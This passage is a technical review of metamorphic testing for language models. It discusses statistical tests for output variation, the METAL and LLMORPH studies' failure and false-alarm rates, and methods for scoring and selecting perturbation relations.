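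Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, adapted the idea to generated text. They sample k outputs for each of the two inputs and calculate two collections of similarity scores. P₀ contains the scores between outputs for the original input, which show how much outputs vary when the input stays the same. P₁ contains the scores between original and perturbed outputs. The effect size measures how much P₀ and P₁ differ.

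To find out whether chance could explain the difference, they pool all 2k outputs, split them at random into two groups of k, and recalculate the effect. They repeat this B times. If c of the shuffled effects are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + c) / (1 + B)

Shuffling reuses the existing outputs, so it costs no further calls to the model.

Testing many perturbations calls for a stricter p-value cut-off, and Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the usual one by the number of perturbations. With METAL's 21 descriptions of the user, 0.05 becomes 0.0024. Five runs per text would be too few, because ten outputs can be split into two groups of five in only 252 ways, so the p-value can hardly fall below 1/252, or 0.004. Six runs allow 924 splits, which is just enough to make a positive result possible.

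In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" in front of a healthcare question. They expected medical roles not to change the answers and roles such as comedian or child to change them. For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect, but two of the four other roles did. For the small model Gemma-2-9B, three of the medical roles had a significant effect and none of the other roles did. These models are old, but a tester who tried only the comedian and child roles on Gemma would have concluded that it was stable.

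Another experiment combines the two kinds in one score. The researchers asked for recommendations about heart disease and changed details of the patient. The recommendations should change if a new cholesterol level moves the patient into another risk group, but not if the patient only gets a new name. At each p-value cut-off, they counted how many changes of each kind the test detected. A good model has many detections among the relevant changes and few among the irrelevant ones. Phi-3 was best when they allowed detections for 1% of the irrelevant changes, and Mistral-7B was best at 5%.

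With enough runs, a statistical test will detect even a fall from 90% to 89%, which few users would care about. So the tester should also decide how large an effect matters. This is especially important for discrepancy relations, because if the right label has changed, a small shift in the probabilities is still a failure even if it is statistically significant. The tester should require the most common label to change.

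### Setting α from unperturbed runs

The tester can use the same idea to choose the threshold α for generated text. The tester runs a sample of source inputs several times, measures the distances between outputs for the same input, and sets α so that 95% of these distances fall within it. Chance alone should then cause violations in about 5% of tests, so a failure rate well above that suggests that the perturbation is responsible. Running many inputs a few times each is better than running a few inputs many times, because some inputs naturally produce more varied answers than others. Repeated runs of one input also add less information than the number of pairs suggests. Ten runs give 45 pairs, but each output appears in nine of them, so the distances are not independent.

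The threshold β for discrepancy relations needs the same check. If repeated answers are often 0.3 apart, a model that ignores the change will often pass a test that requires a distance of at least 0.2.

However, a model's outputs may vary more than they should, and an α based on their spread can then be too large. If a model names Santiago as the capital of Chile in half of its runs and Lima in the other half, a test that uses this α will accept either answer. A tester who has also set a threshold from labelled pairs of outputs should use the smaller of the two values.

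### Rerunning LLMORPH's failures

Most studies run each test once or a few times, according to Zheng and colleagues. To check how much this mattered for their tool LLMORPH, Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests nine times with the same follow-up texts. Counting the original run, 62% of these tests failed in at least six of ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten. 8% never failed again.

The 28% is stronger evidence than the 62%. If a model chose between two labels by tossing a coin, half of the tests that failed the first time would fail in at least six of ten runs, but only about 0.2% would fail in all ten.

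Cho and colleagues also had people judge a sample of the violations, which makes it possible to compare real faults with false alarms.

| Violations | Failed in all ten runs |
|---|---|
| Real faults | 21% |
| False alarms caused by the perturbation | 46% |
| False alarms caused by comparing the outputs | 0–11%, depending on the type |

A badly perturbed text stays the same in every run, so the model keeps giving an answer that differs from its answer to the original text, often rightly. Comparison errors depend on the output's wording, which changes from run to run. Among tests where the comparison had failed to match "unknown" with a reworded refusal, none failed in all ten runs, and 88% failed in five or fewer.

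Rerunning tests is therefore a poor way to identify real faults. About 62% of the sampled violations were real. Keeping only those that failed in all ten runs would leave this share at about 60%, because it would remove most of the comparison errors but increase the proportion of violations caused by bad perturbations. It would also discard nearly four fifths of the real faults.

Cho and colleagues conclude that inconsistent results are not a major concern, but they didn't rerun the tests that had passed, because that would have taken too much computation. A test that fails 10% of the time has a 90% chance of passing its only run, so for every such test among the 99,099 failures, about nine others probably passed.

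## What large test runs found, and how many alarms were false

Two teams have run large tests of language models using relations like these, one with METAL in 2023 and one with LLMORPH in 2025. Both found many violations, but only the LLMORPH team had people check a sample of them to see how many were real faults.

### METAL's run

METAL tested PaLM, ChatGPT and Llama 2 with 900 source texts and 273 relations, of which 240 were for robustness, 21 for fairness, and 12 for non-determinism and efficiency. The relations covered three classification tasks and three generation tasks. In their 2025 follow-up, Hyun and colleagues noted that a relation that was effective for one application could be less effective for another, and that nobody had yet found one that worked well for every application.

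Cho and colleagues point out that the METAL study never measured false alarms. Its failure rates, such as the roughly 90% for fairness tests in question answering, therefore can't be read as the share of answers that were faulty. The three models it tested are also long out of date, so METAL matters today mainly for its templates and its method of ranking relations.

### LLMORPH's run

Cho and colleagues picked 36 relations from their catalogue of 191. They favoured relations that METAL had used, that were common across tasks, or that were easy to understand, because a vague relation is easy to implement wrongly. They drew 1,000 source texts from each of four public datasets.

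| Task | Dataset | Average length in words | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | SQuAD2 | 137 | 12% |
| Natural language inference | SNLI | 20 | 17% |
| Sentiment analysis | SST2 | 19 | 25% |
| Relation extraction | Re-DocRED | 182 | 32% |

Not every relation suits every task, so the team tested 108 pairings of a relation with a task on GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106), Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The failure rates were 14%, 18% and 21%, respectively. The team reports 561,267 tests in total, but its tables account for about 2% fewer.

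The average failure rate over the 36 relations was 18% and the median was 15%, but individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%, partly because some are stricter than others. The two at 0% are for natural language inference. One of them requires that if a first sentence entails a second and the second entails a third, the label for the first and third is not "contradiction", so either of the other two possible labels passes. The relation at 80% swaps two entities in a one-way relationship and requires the model to name the opposite relationship in its own words.

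One of the 36 relations leaves the text unchanged, yet its failure rate was 10%. These failures must therefore come from variation between runs or from errors in comparing the outputs.

This gives a rough baseline for the others. The team tested inserting random words on almost the same number of texts from the same four tasks, and 17% of those tests failed, so more than half of the violations might have occurred without the extra words. The failure rate was 10% for capital letters, changes of tense and changes between singular and plural, and 11% for l33t spelling. For most of these, the baseline is probably a little lower than 10%, because their tests include a larger share of questions and inference pairs, which fail less often. Even so, these changes may have revealed few failures that asking twice would not have revealed.

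### Equivalence and discrepancy side by side

| Relation | Expected effect on the output | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Same | 10% |
| Capital letters | Same | 10% |
| Translate into another language and back | Same | 16% |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Replace words with synonyms | Same | 19% |
| Misspell a word | Same | 20% |
| Replace a word with another of the same category | Same | 37% |
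| Replace words with antonyms | Different | 27% |
| Add a negation | Different | 27% |
| Remove keywords | Different | 39% |

The three discrepancy relations average 31%, well above most of the equivalence relations. These figures don't establish that language models overlook relevant changes more often than they overreact to irrelevant ones.

Failure rates on equivalence and discrepancy tests can't be compared directly, because a model that picked one of three labels at random would fail 67% of equivalence tests but only 33% of discrepancy tests. If the tests are valid, a discrepancy failure rate of 31% is only slightly better than chance.

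Many of the reported violations are probably false alarms. SQuAD2 deliberately includes questions that the supplied text doesn't answer, and the correct reply to these is "unknown". Removing a keyword from such a question seldom makes it answerable, so a model that correctly writes "unknown" both times violates a relation that expects the answer to change. Neutral inference pairs cause the same problem because they usually stay neutral after a negation. LLMORPH's strict threshold for counting free-form answers as different may add more false alarms.

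The dataset labels give some indication of how common this is. In the tests that removed keywords, the model's first answer was right in 69% of cases, and the relation failed in about half of those. If all these tests were valid, the models in those failed cases kept an answer that the removal had made wrong. It seems more likely that removing the keyword often made no difference to the right answer.

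The published figures also contain an unexplained mismatch. For removed keywords, the reported failure rate is 39%, but the failed tests add up to 52% in the comparison with labels. The other two discrepancy relations show a similar gap, while most of the equivalence relations don't. Discrepancy relations have higher failure rates than equivalence relations by either count, but their exact rates are uncertain.

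The 37% for replacing a word with another of the same category is a reason for caution with equivalence relations too, because a correct model has to change its answer if the replaced name is the answer to the question.

### What labelled data adds

Cho and colleagues used labelled datasets to compare metamorphic testing with ordinary testing against correct answers. For each test, they checked whether the relation held and whether the model's answer to the source text matched its label.

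| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation failed | 11% | 10% |

In most of the 27%, the model gave wrong but compatible answers for both texts. The relation failed in only about a quarter of the tests with a wrong source answer (10 out of 37).

Relation extraction inflates the share of tests in which the relation held despite a wrong source answer. Measured against the labels, 87% of the models' source answers in this task were wrong, which is hard to believe of GPT-4. Several answers can be correct in this task, but the team compared each answer with a single label. On the other three tasks, the relation held despite a wrong source answer in 13% to 23% of tests.

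The most interesting cases are the 11% of tests in which the relation failed although the source answer was right. Unless the alarm is false, the follow-up answer is wrong, and the label for the source text could not have revealed that. Cho and colleagues describe these cases in their introduction as 11% of failures that traditional testing missed, but the figure is a share of all tests and includes false alarms.

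The comparison also slightly understates what testing with labels can find. Under a valid equivalence relation, the source text's label is also correct for the follow-up text, so a tester with labels could check both answers and find these faults without labelling more texts. The perturbed texts exposed the errors, and the relation let testers notice them without labels.

Cho and colleagues suggest combining the methods by using violations to find texts worth labelling by hand. Their own results show a limit to this approach. The table is calculated from their rounded figures, so each entry in the last column could be off by a few points.

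| Task | Source answer wrong in all tests | Source answer wrong in tests with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 24% | 25% |
| Natural language inference | 29% | 32% |
| Sentiment analysis | 18% | 19% |
| Relation extraction | 87% | 88% |

Within each task, a violation hardly raised the chance that the source answer was wrong. A person who labelled only the source texts of failed tests would find about as many errors as in a random sample of the same size. To benefit from the violations, they would also have to check the follow-up texts and answers.

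### How many violations were real

To find out how many alarms were false, Cho and colleagues drew three violations at random from each combination of model, task and relation. This gave 967 violations, although their introduction and later papers say 937. Three of the researchers divided these among themselves and judged each one on a web page that highlighted the differences between the two inputs and between the two outputs. They considered 62% to be real faults.

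The causes of the other 38% varied by task:

| Task | How LLMORPH compared outputs | False alarms from the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | Similarity score | Common. Failure to match "unknown" with a reworded refusal caused 31% of this task's false alarms. |
| Natural language inference | Exact match of labels | None |
| Sentiment analysis | Difference between two numbers | Few |
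| Relation extraction | Similarity score | Common. Two different but correct answers caused 24% of this task's false alarms. |

Bad perturbations were the most common cause of false alarms overall. They changed the text too much for an equivalence relation or too little for a discrepancy relation. But they can't have caused much more than half of the false alarms. When the team reran the failed tests, 46% of the false alarms from perturbations recurred in all ten runs, compared with 23% of all false alarms. If perturbations had caused much more than half, their recurrences alone would have pushed the overall rate above 23%. Improving the comparison of outputs is therefore worth nearly as much effort as improving the perturbations, at least for free-form answers.

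The 62% is an average over combinations, not the share of real faults among all violations. If one relation produces 10 violations, of which 90% are real, and another produces 90, of which 30% are real, sampling both equally gives 60%, but only 36 of the 100 violations are real. Cho and colleagues sampled equally so that relations with many violations wouldn't dominate, so multiplying 18% by 62% gives only a rough estimate of the share of tests that revealed a real fault (about 11%).

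In their paper on the tool, Cho and colleagues also report that false-alarm rates varied widely around the average, from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task. They recommend three relations because they have a high failure rate and few false alarms: inserting random words, swapping entities in a one-way relationship, and putting nouns and adjectives in capitals, which should strengthen the sentiment.

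The evidence for the last two is thin. Each applies to a single task, so the researchers judged at most nine violations of each, three per model. If all nine had been real faults, the true share could still be as low as 72%, at 95% confidence. There is more evidence for word insertion, with up to 36 violations judged across four tasks.

Cho and colleagues also collected false-alarm rates from 15 earlier studies of language software. Translation tests had some of the highest rates. PatInv, the tool that requires two translations to differ, had rates between 23% and 57%. A study of coreference resolution, which means working out which words refer to the same thing, reported no false alarms, and a study of answering questions about a supplied text reported 2% to 3%.

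From this comparison they conclude that language models don't produce substantially more false alarms than older systems did, and Terragni repeats the point. That reading is generous, because LLMORPH's average of 38% is higher than the worst rate in 11 of the 15 studies. A fairer conclusion is that false-alarm rates this high had occurred before, mostly in translation. LLMORPH's range of tasks doesn't fully explain its high average, because one earlier study that also covered several tasks reported only 2% to 8%.

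### Ranking relations

With false alarms this common, a tester who ranked relations by failure rate alone would tend to pick those that damage the text most. METAL's designers therefore multiply the failure rate by the quality of the perturbation, which for meaning-preserving changes is the similarity between the original and the perturbed text:

score = failure rate × similarity

Hyun and colleagues illustrate this with the mild and the severe misspelling of "Nothing - All good for purpose." They suppose a failure rate of 0.33 for the mild version and 0.68 for the severe one.

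| Version | Failure rate | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nohting! - All god for purpoes" | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| "Nohin! - All od fr purpe" | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The severe version causes twice as many failures but gets about a quarter of the score. This makes sense if we treat similarity as the chance that a violation is real. Of 100 tests with the mild version, 33 would fail, and 29 of those failures would be real. With the severe version, 68 would fail, but only 7 of those failures would be real.

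Similarity is not really such a probability, though, because deleting "not" can reverse a text's meaning while leaving most of the text intact. The formula also gives the same score when the two values are swapped, so a relation with a failure rate of 0.87 and a similarity of 0.33 would score 0.29 as well. If similarity were such a probability, both relations would find 29 real faults in 100 tests, but the first would produce 4 false alarms and the second 58, so someone who has to read the violations would much prefer the first.

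The order of multiplying and averaging also affects the result. In the 2025 algorithm, Hyun and colleagues multiply the two values for each text and then average the results, but in their illustration they multiply two averages. Suppose a relation leaves one text almost intact (similarity 0.95) and the model passes, but mangles another (0.15) and the model fails. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.28. Multiplying text by text and then averaging gives 0.15/2 = 0.08, which is the better figure because the only failure came from the mangled text.

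#### Scores for discrepancy relations

Rewarding similarity does not work for discrepancy relations, which expect the output to change. For example, changing "The" to "This" in the review "The kettle is not good" leaves the text almost identical, so the similarity is very high. A correct model gives the same label and so fails the discrepancy test. The score would rank this useless perturbation at the top.

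According to Hyun and colleagues, METAL avoids this by rewarding *difference* when a perturbation alters the meaning. That removes the worst cases, but replacing the whole review with "Lorem ipsum" now scores better than deleting "not", even though deleting "not" is the better test. For discrepancy relations, a more useful score would be the failure rate multiplied by the share of texts whose correct answer changed. A tester can estimate that share from a labelled sample of follow-up texts.

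The 2025 study uses similarity to decide how a mixed chain of perturbations should affect the output. If a chain replaces "good" with "bad" and swaps two letters elsewhere in a long review, the method may well require the label to stay the same. When a correct model changes its label, the method records a false alarm as a failure and gives it a high weight, as it would an excellent test.

#### Overlap between relations

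Scoring each relation separately also ignores overlap. If two relations fail on exactly the same texts, the second adds nothing. METAL estimated each relation's contribution with Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result fairly among its contributors. A relation's Shapley value is how much the group's result increases when that relation joins, averaged over every possible order of joining.

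For example, suppose the result is the number of different texts on which at least one relation fails. Relations A and B both fail on the same 30 texts, and C fails on 20 others. Whichever of A and B is added first contributes 30 texts and the other contributes none, so each has a Shapley value of 15. C always contributes 20, so it has the highest Shapley value despite having the lowest failure rate.

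The benefit depends on how the tester defines the group's result. If that result is the sum of all failures, overlap doesn't lower any relation's Shapley value, which equals that relation's own number of failures.

Zheng and colleagues describe fairness tests in which Giramata and colleagues ordered metamorphic relations by the measured diversity of their sentences. Testing in this order found faults at a higher rate than testing in random order and reached the first failure sooner.

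### Searching for a cheap group

Running every relation on every text is expensive, and chaining perturbations makes the number of possible relations practically unlimited. Hyun and colleagues therefore used a program to search for groups of relations that reveal many failures at low cost, measured in tokens, the pieces of words that providers charge for.

Their program starts with 100 random groups of 3 to 30 relations, and each relation chains one to four perturbations. It scores every group on 50 texts, then makes new groups by combining parts of good ones and by randomly adding, removing or replacing relations. It repeats this more than a thousand times. The team compared four versions of this evolutionary search with random search, on sentiment analysis and summarisation with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

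All four versions beat random search. The best, MOEA/D, took roughly 13 to 19 hours per run for sentiment analysis, while the others took about 4 to 6. For summarisation, it took nearly ten times as long as the others. A simpler genetic algorithm performed almost as well, which makes it the more practical choice for most teams.

The scoring limits what any of these searches can find. The simpler algorithm minimises

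½ · (1 − average score of the relations) + ½ · (normalised token cost)

The first term uses an average, so adding a relation improves it only if the new relation scores above the current average, regardless of whether it finds faults that the others miss. The second term gets worse with every addition. Both terms therefore favour small groups of the highest-scoring relations, even if these all fail on the same texts. Counting the distinct texts on which a group fails, as in the Shapley example, would instead favour relations that fail on different texts.

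Three perturbations appeared in the best groups for both models and both tasks: l33t spelling, adding random words and replacing synonyms. Hyun and colleagues call them "silver bullets". LLMORPH's results support this only in part. Synonyms and random words did slightly better than the median relation, but l33t spelling had the lowest failure rate of the seven character-level perturbations taken from METAL, barely above the rate for unchanged text. Both studies included Llama 3.1 70B and sentiment analysis, so the difference probably comes from how heavily each tool altered the text and how each scored the result. Testers should therefore check how well a perturbation works on their own system.

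### Do the rates apply to current models?

GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 are several generations older than the models of late 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated LLMORPH's experiment on newer models at a similar scale, and the more recent evidence is patchy.

In a preliminary test with PromptOps, Zheng and colleagues gave yes/no questions to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are newer than GPT-4 but also old by now. The models changed their answers at rates from small to over 30%, depending on the setting. One of the nine kinds of perturbation inserted a reference to time, which can change the right answer, so some of the changes may have been correct.

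*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tests whether a more recent model, GPT-5.4, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B can detect faulty refactoring. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. The researchers then altered the programs in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as adding comments or unused code, and both models performed about as well as before. For GPT-5.4, added comments caused no errors and extra variable declarations caused the most.

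This is good evidence of stability because such changes to code can leave a program's behavior exactly the same, as adding a comment does. Paraphrasing a sentence can change its meaning, so we can't infer much from this result about how these models handle altered prose.

The best recent figures for text come from Humanity's First Exam, on which the strongest models answered nearly all the questions correctly, including the variants. That suggests a real-fault rate far below LLMORPH's. But Chen and Besenk found in 2026 that small specialised models still relied on shortcuts such as particular names, single words and formatting.

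As models improve, false alarms will not fall as quickly as real faults, because a bad perturbation is bad for every model. By the rough calculation above, about 11 in 100 LLMORPH tests revealed a real fault and 7 were false alarms. If a new model had a tenth of the real faults and the same number of false alarms, its failure rate would be 8%, but only 14% of its violations would be real. A team that reused LLMORPH's relations without better checks would spend most of its time on false alarms.

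Cho and colleagues noticed that the models sometimes answered suspiciously well when the text was badly damaged, probably because they had seen these public datasets in training. This may have lowered the measured failure rates, so the rates on a company's private texts could be higher.

Terragni recommends paying more attention to changes in the failure rate than to the rate itself. A team would start with five to ten relations chosen for its own system, run them whenever the model or the prompt changes, and investigate if the rate moves. False alarms matter less when comparing runs, because many of them recur in every run.

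This works best if the team saves the follow-up texts and reuses them, since a language model that writes new paraphrases each time will also produce new false alarms. At a failure rate of 18%, two runs of 1,000 different tests each can easily differ by 3 percentage points by chance. The rate may also rise after a switch to a better model because the new model responds correctly to perturbed texts whose changed meaning the old one missed. The team has to read a sample of the new violations to find out whether this happened.
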